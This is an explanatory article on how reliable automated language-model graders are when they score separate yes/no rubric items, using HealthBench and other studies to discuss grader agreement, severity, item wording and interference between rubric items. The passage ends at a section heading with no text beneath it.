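# Reliability of automated graders that score separate rubric items in model evaluation

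## What it means for item-by-item grading to be reliable

A rubric is an explicit list of criteria for judging a piece of work. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts the rubrics used for language models by how finely they divide quality. A holistic rubric produces one overall judgement. An analytic rubric produces a score for each of several qualities, such as accuracy or clarity. An atomic rubric consists of yes/no statements, so the grader decides whether an answer does something, not how well it does it.

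Atomic rubrics suit the evaluation of language models because much of what people ask the models for, such as medical advice or a research report, has no answer key. An evaluator writes a list of rubric items, each a single requirement such as "states the sample size". A grader then decides whether the answer meets each requirement, and the verdicts add up to a score. The grader is usually another language model with a prompt, but it can also be a trained classifier or an ordinary program.

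Scoring rubric items separately makes each judgement easier to check but does not make the total score reliable. Ten verdicts based on the same misreading provide little more evidence than one. Graders that are accurate enough to tell a strong model from a weak one may also not be accurate enough to decide whether a single answer passes.

### From an answer to a score

One example is HealthBench, a medical benchmark that OpenAI released in 2025. It consists of 5,000 conversations between a model and a patient, carer or clinician. OpenAI produced them partly by synthetic generation and partly by having people probe models for weaknesses, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a suite of medical benchmarks that includes HealthBench, 262 physicians in 60 countries and across 26 specialties wrote 48,562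 distinct rubric items. Each conversation has its own rubric, with a median of 11 items by the count in *ClinConsensus* (2026).

Each item is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things an answer should not do. The model under evaluation writes the next reply in the conversation. The grader, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, receives the conversation, the reply and one item, and returns a short explanation and a verdict of true or false. Each item gets a new call that does not include the other items. This is separate scoring, whereas in joint scoring one grader receives the whole rubric and returns all the verdicts in a single call. OpenAI later checked the grader's verdicts against physicians' verdicts.

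*HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reprints the grader's full prompt, which includes some rules that directly affect the score. If an item contains several requirements, the answer must meet all of them, but examples after "such as" or "including" are optional. For an item with negative points, the grader must report whether the fault is present. If it reported whether the answer was good instead, it would deduct points from the best answers.

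The score of one answer is then:

score = points of all items marked as met ÷ sum of the positive points in the rubric

In *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025) test their own company's medical assistant. In one case, a clinician describes a haemophilia patient whose joint bleed continues despite treatment and whose blood pressure is falling. The rubric has four items: telling the clinician in the first sentence or two to call for help (+10), failing to direct the clinician to emergency help (−10), mentioning fluid resuscitation (+7), and giving specific doses for the clotting factor (+8). The assistant's answer mentioned fluids but left out the instruction to call for help and the specific doses. It gained 7 points and lost 10, so it scored −3 out of a possible 25, or −0.12.

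Two of those four verdicts depend on almost the same fact, so the four are not independent. A grader that wrongly credited the answer with an early call for help would probably award the 10 points and also waive the penalty, raising the score from −0.12 to 0.68.

The last step is to average the scores over conversations. Each conversation counts equally however many items its rubric has (*Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, 2026), so an item in a short rubric weighs more than one in a long rubric. HealthBench allows single answers to have negative scores and limits only the final mean to the range from 0 to 1. The scoring code printed by Ravichandran and colleagues instead sets each negative score to zero before averaging. If the same verdicts give two answers scores of −0.12 and 0.50, the mean is 0.19 under HealthBench's rule and 0.25 under the other.

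HealthBench's uneven weights and rubric lengths make calculations by hand awkward, so here is a simpler example. An evaluator has 100 written research reports and a rubric of ten yes/no items worth one point each, such as "states the sample size", "names the source of the data" and "gives the uncertainty of the main estimate". Experts have read every report and recorded a verdict on every item. According to these expert labels, 70 of the 100 reports meet each item, though not necessarily the same 70 each time. That makes 1,000 verdicts, 700 "met" and 300 "unmet", and an average score of 7 out of 10. The evaluator now wants automated graders to do the grading instead.

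### Four ways for graders to be different

Examiners have divided marking in this way for decades. In objective structured clinical examinations (OSCEs), medical students rotate through stations, each with its own task and examiner. Some school exam boards scan the scripts and send each question to a different marker. Both arrangements are meant to ensure that one examiner's severity or first impression affects only part of the total. The parallel with rubric grading is imperfect. Each station examiner sees a separate performance and each question marker sees a separate answer, but the graders of a research report all read the same text, so a polished style can sway all the graders.

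"Ten items, ten graders" can also describe quite different arrangements, and they differ in which errors the graders go on sharing.

The most common method is to grade each item in a separate call to the same model, changing only the item in the prompt. This stops the verdict on one item from influencing the next. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) found such influence when it compared separate with joint scoring on HealthBench. The open model Qwen3-32B gave the same full set of verdicts both ways for only 36% of the answers. Randomness cannot explain this, since every model in the study agreed with itself at a rate of at least 0.98 across repeated gradings with different random seeds. But separate calls still share the model and the rest of the prompt, so they can share errors too. If the model misreads tables, it will miss both a sample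 size and a margin of error that appear in a table, even when it grades them in separate calls.

An evaluator can also vary the prompt, either from item to item or within a single item. Writing special instructions for each item may well improve the verdicts, but item and prompt then change together, so nobody can tell whether an odd result came from the item or from its instructions. Grading the same item under several wordings separates the two, and averaging the results reduces the effect of any one wording. With either method, the same model's knowledge and tendencies still affect every verdict.

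Graders built on different models share fewer errors. In *Autorubric*, which presents an open-source grading framework, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash each apply 931 items to answers from three "deep research" systems, which search the literature and write up what they find. The two graders gave the same verdict 78.5% of the time, so roughly one verdict in five depended on the choice of model. This much disagreement at least means that many of their errors are not shared.

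Some errors are common to many models, however. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three models from different companies and three human annotators scored analyses of human-rights cases. On comprehensiveness, the models agreed with one another at 0.41, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, while the humans agreed at 0.09. But each model's scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.16 to 0.33. The study concludes that the models share a scoring pattern of their own. That is plausible, though noise in the human scores also explains some of the low correlation. If a single annotator's score is as noisy as 0.09 implies, the average of three is still mostly noise, and by the standard formulas even a flawless grader would correlate with it at only about 0.5.

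The largest step is to use a different kind of grader, such as a program or a trained classifier. A program that searches a report for a number next to the word "participants" will miss "forty-two volunteers", but good prose will not affect its verdict. A classifier learns from labelled examples. On a set of student chemistry answers with 27 yes/no items, Rao and Callison-Burch got 78.0% of verdicts right by prompting Gemini 3 Flash without examples and 80.7% with five examples, compared with a published 86.8% for a much older and smaller language model that earlier researchers had trained on the task. But a classifier also learns the mistakes of the people who labelled its training examples, and a test labelled by the same people will not expose them. Both alternatives are still uncommon. According to *ExecRubrics* (2026), which proposes executable items instead, most rubrics consist of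 natural-language items that a person or a language model has to judge.

Scoring items separately, however it is done, does not fix flaws in the items themselves, such as bundling two requirements into one. Suppose an item reads "states the sample size and explains how it was chosen", and a report only states the sample size. Any grader that follows the wording must withhold the point. *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026) examines such bundled items in a HealthBench rubric and predicts that splitting them will raise scores, because partial answers can then earn partial credit.

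### Agreement, reliability and validity

Agreement is how often two graders, or a grader and an expert, give the same verdict. Reliability is the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the things scored rather than from measurement error. Validity is how well the scores support the conclusion someone draws from them. People use these terms loosely, and evaluators often report that a grader is "consistent" as if that established all three.

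Three imaginary graders each score ten of the research reports twice on the item "states the sample size", which seven of the reports meet. Grader A marks the item as met in every report. Grader B marks it as met whenever the methods section contains any number. Grader C understands the item but occasionally makes a mistake.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Marked met | Matches experts |
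|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 7 | – |
| A, both runs | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 10 | 7 of 10 |
| B, both runs | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 7 | 6 of 10 |
| C, first run | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | 6 | 9 of 10 |
| C, second run | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | 8 | 9 of 10 |

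Graders A and B repeat their own scores perfectly, while Grader C agrees with itself on only eight reports, yet Grader C is the best of the three. Grader A marks every report as met without reading it, and it matches the experts on seven reports because most reports meet the item. Since its scores do not vary, the share of their variation that is real cannot be calculated, so a grader can agree with itself perfectly and still have no measurable reliability. Grader B's flaw is harder to spot because its scores vary, the variation repeats exactly, and it marks the correct number of reports as met. But it only detects whether a report contains numbers, and its six matches with the experts are hardly more than a grader would get by marking 70% of reports as met at random (0.7² + 0.3², or 58%).

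Some real graders resemble B. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 language models on about 541,000 judgements, most of which asked which of two answers was better. Two models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had self-agreement of at least 0.95 across repeated runs, but they also favoured answers because of their position, departing from an even split by 19 and 12.5 percentage points respectively. This bias does not carry over directly to yes/no items, which have no second answer to favour, but repeated runs can also fail to expose biases in yes/no grading. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compared two small, older models on single-answer scoring. The model that repeated its scores exactly 97.3% of the time followed human ratings less closely than the one that did so 92.3% of the time.

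Sources disagree about whether a grader must be reliable to be valid. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on measuring AI systems, takes the traditional position that a procedure whose results change at every run cannot be measuring anything about the model. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) argues that a grader's reliability and validity, as the paper defines them, do not bound each other. The traditional position seems right for a single score, since pure noise supports no conclusion. But an average can be accurate even when individual verdicts are inconsistent. Grader C's verdicts change between runs, but its errors go in both directions, and its average over the two runs is exactly the experts' seven.

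Even when a grader agrees with experts on every item, its scores may not be valid, because the rubric itself can be flawed. A report can state its sample size, name its data source and earn all ten points, yet still reach a worthless conclusion. A grader that applied the rubric perfectly would still give that report full marks.

### True score, error and severity

Classical test theory, the early-twentieth-century framework behind most exam statistics, starts from one equation:

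observed score = true score + error

The true score here is a technical notion. It is the average that would emerge if the same procedure scored the same report over and over, so the error averages out to zero by definition. A grader that always takes off half a point therefore has a "true score" half a point too low, and the equation hides the problem. For rubric grading it helps to split the terms further:

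observed score = expert score + steady error + varying error

A steady, general tendency to score below the reference is called severity, and the opposite is leniency. Averaging repeated runs reduces run-to-run variation but not steady error. Suppose a grader's total for a research report is on average half a point too low and varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 1 point. Averaging 25 independent runs cuts the standard deviation to 0.2 points, but the score is still on average half a point too low.

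Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, measured such an error on material close to the running example. Zhu constructed short science answers so that the correct verdict on each of ten yes/no items was known in advance, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade them. Over the 180 answers with usable output, the grader's totals correlated strongly with the correct totals (0.92), but it accepted 10.4% of the items that an answer did not meet and rejected only 0.1% of those it did. Nearly all its mistakes gave undeserved credit, and the average total was 0.46 items too high.

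This kind of leniency adds more to the scores of answers that miss more items. An answer that meets none of the ten items would gain about one point, and one that meets all ten would gain nothing. The errors were also concentrated in a few items, with five of the 130 different items accounting for 25 of the 85 mistakes. More runs would mostly have repeated those mistakes.

Steady error shows up when someone changes the grader. Flathers and colleagues reran OpenAI's evaluation of GPT-4.1 on the 1,000 hardest HealthBench conversations with the original grader and got 0.157, compared with the published 0.16. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for an open-source version of the benchmark, lists results from a cheaper grader, GPT-4o mini. On the full benchmark, this grader gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 0.22, compared with the published 0.16, but gave GPT-4o the published score of 0.32. The change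 of grader seems to have raised the weaker model's score but not the stronger one's, so subtracting a constant from both would not correct the error.

### Reliable for what purpose

A grader is reliable only with respect to particular scores and a particular use of them. The same verdicts can be reliable enough for one purpose and useless for another.

Consider first an evaluator who wants to rank individual answers. How well this works depends on how much the answers differ, and the research reports allow an extreme illustration. Suppose the ten items are unrelated, so that meeting one says nothing about meeting the next. The totals then have a variance of 10 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 2.1. Now suppose instead that the same 70 reports meet every item and the other 30 meet none; the variance is 21. A common reliability coefficient for yes/no items, KR-20, is for ten items:

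KR-20 = (10 ÷ 9) × (1 − 2.1 ÷ variance of the totals)

It equals 0 in one case and 1 in the other, although the cases differ only in the reports being graded. The same share of reports meets each item in both cases, and the example assumes that the experts' verdicts are always correct.

Zhu found the same thing with a real grader, Claude Haiku 4.5. KR-20 was 0.5223 on its verdicts and 0.5231 on the correct verdicts, so the value depended mainly on the answers and items. In simulations that held the grader's error rate at its measured 4.72%, changing the spread in answer quality moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68. A coefficient reported without the spread of scores therefore shows little about how good the grader is.

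Ranking models is usually easier, because each model's score averages over many answers and the varying errors largely cancel. Flathers and colleagues had three graders from different companies score 20 models on 610 mental-health conversations from HealthBench. The rankings were nearly the same, with rank correlations of 0.926 to 0.947 (1 means identical order), but the top five models were statistically tied. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, repeated each grading ten times. The noise was small enough for the benchmark to tell strong models from weak ones, but about as large as the typical gap between neighbours in the table. In Rao and Callison-Burch's comparison, both graders ranked the three research systems in the same order, but the first system's lead over the second was statistically significant under only one grader.

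Graders need to be most reliable when scores are compared with a fixed threshold, because their severity then affects the result. If the same graders score every report, a constant deduction doesn't change the ranking, but it does change the pass rate. The three graders in the mental-health study ranked models almost identically, but the most lenient scored 0.077 above the overall mean and the strictest 0.045 below it. That difference of 0.122 is larger than the gap between the first and fifteenth of the 20 models. A developer who had promised to release only models scoring above 0.55 could therefore keep or break that promise depending on which grader it chose.

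Grading errors affect pass/fail decisions on single answers when those answers are near the pass mark. Zhu's grader made the correct decision for 96% of answers when the pass mark was four items and for 90% when it was six. If the pass mark for the 100 research reports is 7, the average expert score, a grader that scores every report one point too low will keep the reports in the same order but fail all those that the experts scored at exactly 7.

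## Writing rubric items that graders can score consistently

The wording of an item limits how consistently anyone can score it. If two experts read "describes the data adequately" and expect different things, no grader can agree with both. Rubric authors can prevent much of this disagreement by deciding how many requirements each item contains, which verdicts it allows, and whether graders should check that something is present or judge how good it is.

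### One requirement or several

The usual advice is to give each item a single requirement, so that the grader never has to decide how to score a report that meets only half of an item. It is less clear whether splitting items also makes automated graders agree more with human raters. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B with human raters on school essays. It measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of scores put the essays in the same order and 0 when the orders are unrelated.

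On an essay task with a complicated overall rubric, GPT-4o's overall scores had an agreement of 0.44 with human scores. When it scored five qualities separately, such as organisation and word choice, four of the five scores agreed more closely with human scores than the overall score did. On two tasks with simpler rubrics, the overall score agreed better than any of the separate scores. Splitting therefore seems to help when the original rubric is complicated, but not for Llama, whose overall score agreed better than all of its separate scores even on the complicated rubric.

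These were graded qualities, not yes/no items, so the result is only a reason not to assume that more items are always better. It is reasonable to split an item in two when a report could meet one part but miss the other and the evaluator cares about the difference.

### Yes/no or graded

*RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared yes/no with three-level scoring on long research reports. Its benchmark has 101 questions of the kind people give to research agents and 2,593 rubric items, with 20 to 43 per question. One person drafted each question and its items, a second went through them with the first, and a third made final changes. All had strong technical backgrounds but were not specialists in every topic. Three commercial research agents answered the questions, and nine annotators judged the resulting 303 reports. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then graded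 the same reports.

With the verdicts "satisfied", "partially satisfied" and "not satisfied", the graders matched the annotators with a macro F1 of 0.53 to 0.57. (Macro F1 is an accuracy measure that gives each kind of verdict equal weight.) When the researchers counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied", the score rose to between 0.72 and 0.76. They concluded that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell good reports from bad ones.

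The rise overstates the benefit of yes/no scoring. If all verdicts are equally common, random guessing earns about 0.33 with three verdicts and 0.5 with two. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the average rises from 0.32 to 0.46, a smaller gain. Merging two verdicts also automatically removes every disagreement between them. The comparison therefore shows that people and models disagree about what counts as partial, but it doesn't show that a grader judges better when asked a yes/no question.

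Yes/no scoring is still the more practical choice here, because removing partial credit lowered the three agents' scores by 6 to 8 percentage points but did not change their order. An evaluator who wants to reward a half-met requirement can often write two yes/no items instead of adding a middle level. For questions with several possible answers in no particular order, such as which study design a report used, Rao and Callison-Burch's framework also accepts items with unordered categories.

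### Presence or quality

To score "names a limitation of the study", a grader only has to check whether a limitation is present, but "discusses the limitations well" leaves the grader to decide how good is good enough. Sharma and colleagues found that graders and annotators disagreed slightly more often on items about citations and about combining sources than on other kinds. The researchers suspect that models struggle to judge what counts as an adequate reference or argument.

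A rubric author can turn many quality items into presence items by stating a threshold, such as "names at least one limitation and says how it could change the main finding". This makes the verdict easier to check, but a report can then earn the point with a trivial limitation.

It also helps to word items so that "met" means the reply contains something. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) tested graders on a HealthBench item that a reply meets only if it does not ask the user for more information. They invented a reply consisting entirely of follow-up questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the reply failed the item but then marked it as met. GPT-6 Luna returned the same wrong verdict without an explanation. This is a single invented case, but the mistake is easy to avoid by having the item name the fault, "asks the user for more information", and carry negative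 points. For a rubric made up only of faults, Rao and Callison-Burch's framework starts the score at 1 and deducts from there.

### Examples in the wording

Short examples inside an item seem to help a little. Sharma and colleagues scored their reports using items with and without examples such as "e.g. a cited study", and the examples raised yes/no agreement with annotators by 0.01 to 0.03.

Another method is to show the grader sample answers with their correct scores. Huynh and colleagues gave graders three scored essays, one good, one middling and one poor, along with more context about the task. GPT-4o's agreement with people rose on all 13 essay qualities, in the best case from 0.36 to 0.47. Llama's results were mixed, and its agreement on word choice fell from 0.55 to 0.51 on one task. On a separate set of yes/no questions about whether answers followed instructions, sample answers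 made almost no difference to either model. This is probably because those samples illustrated different yes/no questions from the one being scored, whereas the sample essays responded to the same essay question as the essay being graded. An example should therefore illustrate the item being scored, preferably with an answer that only just meets it or only just fails it.

### When the grader cannot tell

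A yes/no item forces a verdict even when neither answer is right. This happens for two different reasons, and they need different treatment.

An item may not apply to a given report. For example, "Gives the uncertainty of the main estimate" makes no sense for a report that contains no estimate. If such a report meets seven of the other nine items, it scores 0.70 if the evaluator counts the item as unmet and 0.78 if the evaluator leaves it out. Leaving it out is fairer to that report, but its score is then based on a different set of items from the other reports' scores.

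Alternatively, the grader may lack the evidence. Sharma and colleagues converted their reports from PDF to plain text before grading, which can damage tables. If the sample size was in a damaged table, an "unmet" verdict would penalize the report for a conversion error. A "cannot assess" verdict lets the evaluator find the report, repair the text and grade it again.

Both options also let a grader avoid difficult verdicts. An evaluator who offers them should count how often each grader uses them and have a person check some of those cases.

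### Rewriting a vague item

Suppose the rubric for the 100 research reports contained the item "describes the data adequately". An author could replace it with two items:

- "States how many people or observations the main finding is based on (e.g. 'n = 412' or 'forty-two volunteers'). A percentage alone does not count."
- "Names the source of the data behind the main finding (e.g. a named survey, database or experiment). 'Public data' does not count."

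Each revised rubric item has one requirement, covers whether something is present, and includes an example of a near miss. The phrase "the main finding" specifies which number the grader should look for when a report describes several studies.

However, an expert applying the vague item could mark down a report that generalises from 12 volunteers to a whole country, or one that uses a survey unsuited to its question, and neither new item allows that. Describing the data also now earns up to two points instead of one, so the rubric's author has to halve the weight of each new item or accept that the topic counts for more.

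### Checklists and global ratings

Medical educators have argued about this loss for decades. In a practical exam, an examiner can work through a checklist of steps or give a global rating, a broader judgement on one or more graded scales. Many educators expected checklists to be more objective because each tick requires little judgement.

Several studies have found the opposite. Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, had eight raters watch videos of 22 doctors treating a simulated emergency patient. The raters recorded whether each critical decision was correct and timely, and rated the overall performance out of ten. Read, Bell and colleagues (2015), in *The Use of Global Rating Scales for OSCEs in Veterinary Medicine*, had 12 raters score videos of 12 students at four stations, such as suturing skin and bandaging a horse.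 Half the raters had experience with such exams. Schneider, Stricker and colleagues (2026), in *Abdominal ultrasound performance assessment*, put two assessors at each station, one with detailed instructions for the task and the other with brief general prompts covering the same five areas.

Other studies support checklists. In *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, Nielsen, Gotzsche and Eika (2013) had 45 physicians scan the same healthy man's heart, and two experts independently graded ten of the recordings. *Reliability and Discriminant Validity of a Checklist for Surgical Scrubbing* tested a 22-item list for scrubbing and putting on a gown and gloves before surgery.

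| Study | Checklist or detailed scale | Global or general scale |
|---|---|---|
| Dankbaar and colleagues | 0.30 (correct), 0.39 (timely) | 0.50 |
| Read and colleagues, experienced raters | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Read and colleagues, new raters | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Schneider and colleagues | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Nielsen and colleagues | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| *Reliability and Discriminant Validity of a Checklist for Surgical Scrubbing* | 0.99 | – |

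All the figures are reliability coefficients, for which 1 is perfect. They can be compared within a row but not between rows, because the studies counted different sources of error and different numbers of raters.

Most of these results have another possible explanation. The emergency-care videos came from two cases in which the original examiners had marked 92% and 96% of the checklist decisions as correct and timely. The doctors therefore hardly differed on the checklist, which alone lowers a reliability coefficient. The veterinary raters always completed the checklist first, which may have prepared them to give better global ratings. Both scales used with the ultrasound students were graded, so neither was a yes/no checklist.

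For heart scans, much of the checklist's advantage over the global rating probably came from counting how many images a physician had taken. The experts graded each aspect of each image from 1 to 5, gave 0 for missing images and added up the grades. When the researchers averaged the grades instead, agreement fell from 0.95 to 0.66, close to the 0.61 for the global rating.

The content of the items seems to matter more than their format. Putting on sterile gloves follows a fixed, visible sequence, which leaves raters little room to disagree. In the emergency-care study, raters from different specialties reported disagreeing about which checklist items were relevant, and a yes/no format does not settle such disagreements. Similarly, graders can check "states the sample size" directly, but they may disagree about "uses an appropriate method", which requires judgment.

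### Why a consistent checklist can miss expertise

Checklists reward thoroughness, but Dankbaar and colleagues note that experienced clinicians solve problems accurately without working through every step, whereas a checklist follows a beginner's approach. Read and colleagues describe how a student who performs a step quickly gets the same tick as one who repeats it slowly until it works. Raters can therefore agree completely on the ticks without recording which student is better.

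The evidence for this is mixed too. In the emergency-care study, checklist scores correlated with the global rating at only 0.19. In the heart-scan study, the correlation was 0.88, and both scores separated beginners from consultants about equally well. Raters in that study used the checklist to grade the quality of every image, so its scores could reflect differences in skill that a list of yes/no steps would miss.

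Rubrics for research reports may have the same bias towards thoroughness. Sharma and colleagues found that longer reports tended to score higher for two of three agents, with correlations of about 0.24 to 0.28. Longer reports may contain more of what readers need, or graders may favour length even on specific items. The study could not separate these explanations. In either case, a concise report that leaves out what its readers already know loses points. An evaluator can check for this by having experts also rate a sample of reports overall, then reading those where the overall rating and the item total differ most.

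### Letting models write the items

Expert time is expensive, so evaluators increasingly ask models to write rubrics. In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) had five models write scoring criteria for four kinds of text and then apply them. Most of the criteria resembled human ones, such as coherence and relevance. The researchers then had all the models apply criteria written by GPT-4o and by Llama 3.3. For dialogue, agreement between the models ranged from 0.40 to 0.81, depending on the criterion. For summaries of biomedical papers, agreement was below 0.20 on every criterion and zero on "terminology use".

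The main cause may not be that models wrote the criteria. When the same models scored biomedical summaries with human-written criteria, their scores correlated with people's scores at no more than 0.30. The models evidently applied criteria that require specialist knowledge poorly, whoever wrote the criteria. The criteria described broad qualities, so the results may not apply to narrow yes/no items.

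Models can do more damage when they elaborate on existing items. When Sharma and colleagues had a model reword their items with extra qualifiers and examples, yes/no agreement with annotators fell from 0.72–0.76 to 0.51–0.56. Han and Kim told a model to reword rubrics without adding anything new, and agreement with people changed by less than 0.01 on all three of their datasets. The extra qualifiers probably caused the drop, since they change what an item requires. The annotators likely judged the reports against the original wording, so the graders would have been applying different requirements.

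### Dropping unclear items or rewriting them

When several graders disagree about an item, its wording may be unclear. Evaluators can use this disagreement to decide which items to drop or rewrite, without collecting expert labels. In 2026, one study tried dropping such items and another tried rewriting them, and the two studies seem to contradict each other.

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) dropped rubric items in *CalibratedRubric*. An earlier method kept an item only if all graders agreed on every answer, which becomes too strict as the number of answers grows. Suppose three graders each make independent mistakes on 4.5% of answers. They agree on any one answer with probability 0.955³ + 0.045³, or 87%, and on all of ten answers with probability 25%. Over 100 research reports, the method would have about a one in a million chance of keeping a perfectly clear item.

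Their replacement estimates how often the graders agree:

estimated agreement = (answers on which all graders agree + 1) ÷ (all answers + 2)

If three graders agree on an item for 85 of the 100 reports, the item scores 86 ÷ 102, or 0.84, and passes a threshold of 0.80. An item on which they agree for only 70 reports scores 0.70 and is dropped. On a set of legal tasks, this filter raised agreement with human verdicts, measured by kappa to correct for chance, from 0.604 to 0.743.

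That improvement applies only to the remaining items. Suppose graders are right 95% of the time on seven of the ten research-report items and 70% of the time on the other three, for an average accuracy of 87.5%. Dropping the three difficult items raises the average to 95% without correcting any verdicts, and the rubric no longer covers what those items tested. On two sets of financial tasks, the 0.80 threshold removed more than half of the items.

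Agreement among graders was also a weak guide to agreement with people. The two correlated at only 0.13 across the legal items. The correlation was above 0.55 on the financial tasks, but those used a model's verdicts as the reference instead of people's. Even after filtering, graders can share a tendency to be lenient. On the legal tasks, they marked 56% to 63% of items as met, while people marked 47%.

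The method then selects the items that best separate the systems under evaluation. Among items that otherwise separate systems equally well, usefulness is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance that a system meets the item. This product is 0.21 when p = 0.7 and 0.02 when p = 0.98. On one set of financial tasks, 49 items selected this way reproduced the ranking of systems as accurately as 131 random ones. But an item that nearly every report meets may still be essential. If the evaluator removes "names the source of the data" for being too easy, the scores will not show when a new model stops naming the source.

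Han and Kim had five graders from three companies score a small set of texts, then had a model rewrite the parts of the rubric on which the graders disagreed most. They gave the model the graders' verdicts and reasons but no human labels. As a control, the model also rewrote an equal number of parts chosen at random from the rest of the rubric.

On news summaries, rewriting the disputed parts of the rubric raised agreement among the graders from 0.58 to 0.65, while control edits barely changed it. Agreement with expert ratings did not detectably change (difference −0.007, 95% interval −0.037 to 0.021). The control edits led to slightly better agreement with experts than the targeted edits, though that difference could be chance. On HealthBench and a dialogue dataset, neither kind of agreement clearly improved. The HealthBench test was weak because the rewritten items accounted for only 15%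 of the verdicts.

The two results are compatible. Filtering removes difficult items without changing the wording of the rest, so agreement is measured on an easier set. Rewriting keeps the difficult items, so any improvement has to come from better verdicts. Whoever rewrites an unclear item also has to decide what it means, and the graders' disagreements show only that it has several readings, not which one the experts intended.

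Suppose a rubric item is "States the sample size", and a study recruited 120 people and analysed 97, but the report mentions only the 120. Some graders mark the item as met and others do not. A model could end the disagreement by adding "either number counts" to the item, but if the experts wanted the number analysed, every grader would then wrongly mark it as met. Han and Kim suggest using disagreement to find such items, and a small set of human labels or the original instructions to decide what they should mean. In this example, it would be enough to ask the experts which number they wanted.

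## Giving each item its own grader or scoring the rubric together

An evaluator with 100 research reports and a ten-item rubric can send a grader one item at a time, which takes 1,000 calls, or the whole rubric at once, which takes 100. The usual advice is to score items separately. Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, suggests grading each dimension with an isolated model instead of using one model for all of them. The guide draws on the company's practical experience and cites no experiment for this advice.

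The main worry about scoring the rubric together is the halo effect, in which a general impression, or one item, influences the scores given to other items. For example, a grader that has just given a report credit for describing its data carefully may be more likely to credit its conclusions too. Grading each item in a separate call changes many verdicts and seems to weaken the halo effect, but there is much less evidence that it makes individual verdicts more accurate.

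### How the other items change a verdict

Ideally, a grader would return the same verdict on an item whatever else was on the list. Researchers at Peking University and Tencent call departures from this rubric interference. In *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation*, from August 2026, they looked for it with four tests. Each test keeps the answer and the item fixed and changes only the rest of the list:

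- Expansion compares the verdict on an item scored alone with the verdict on it in the full rubric.
- Subsetting compares the verdict in a small set of items with the verdict in a larger set that contains the small one.
- Reordering shuffles the list.
- Noise injection adds items from unrelated conversations.

The researchers ran these tests on four open models. On HealthBench, with at most ten items per answer, the following shares of yes/no verdicts stayed the same:

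| Grader | Alone or in full rubric | Reordered | Unrelated items added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.3% | 78.3% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.9% | 88.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 87.4% | 88.8% | 89.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88.7% | 90.0% | 89.2% |

Qwen3-32B gave the same verdict 88.7% of the time whether it scored the items separately or together, and its full set of verdicts matched for 36% of answers. That is close to the 30% expected if each of ten verdicts independently had an 11.3% chance of changing, so the changes seem to be scattered over many answers rather than concentrated in a few difficult ones.

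Reordering the rubric items changed nearly as many of Qwen3-32B's verdicts as switching from separate to joint scoring did. Some of the disagreement between the two modes therefore probably arises because joint verdicts depend on the arbitrary order of the items.

The models' self-agreement of at least 0.98 is weaker evidence against chance variation than it looks. The study used greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most likely next word, so repeated gradings are almost identical even when two verdicts are almost equally likely. Some of the verdicts that changed may have been close calls that would have changed with any small edit to the prompt.

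The likely mechanism is that a model that scores the items together writes its analyses in sequence, so later ones can draw on earlier ones. The researchers measured attention, the weight a model gives to each part of the text as it writes, in ten samples from Qwen3-14B. While writing its analysis of the second item, the model gave about 17% of its attention to its analysis of the first.

Scoring items together instead of separately can change the item scores without changing the total. Qwen3-14B graded an answer to a fill-in-the-blank question about business ethics, giving 3 out of 5 for comprehension, 3 for factual support and 4 for readability when it scored the items separately, and 4, 2 and 4 when it scored them together. The total was 10 both times. On a set of science questions with items scored from 0 to 4, Qwen3-32B gave every item the same score in both modes for only 25% of answers,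 but its totals in the two modes correlated at 0.91. Interference between items therefore matters more to someone who wants to know which items a model fails than to someone who only ranks answers.

Further training can reduce interference. The researchers trained each model to reason about an item in a joint call as it would if it saw the item alone. On the science questions, this raised the share of answers with identical scores from 22% to 59% for Qwen3-8B. It made no difference for Qwen3-32B on HealthBench, where the share stayed at 36%. The method also needs access to a model's weights, so it can't be used with most commercial graders.

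### Which verdict is right

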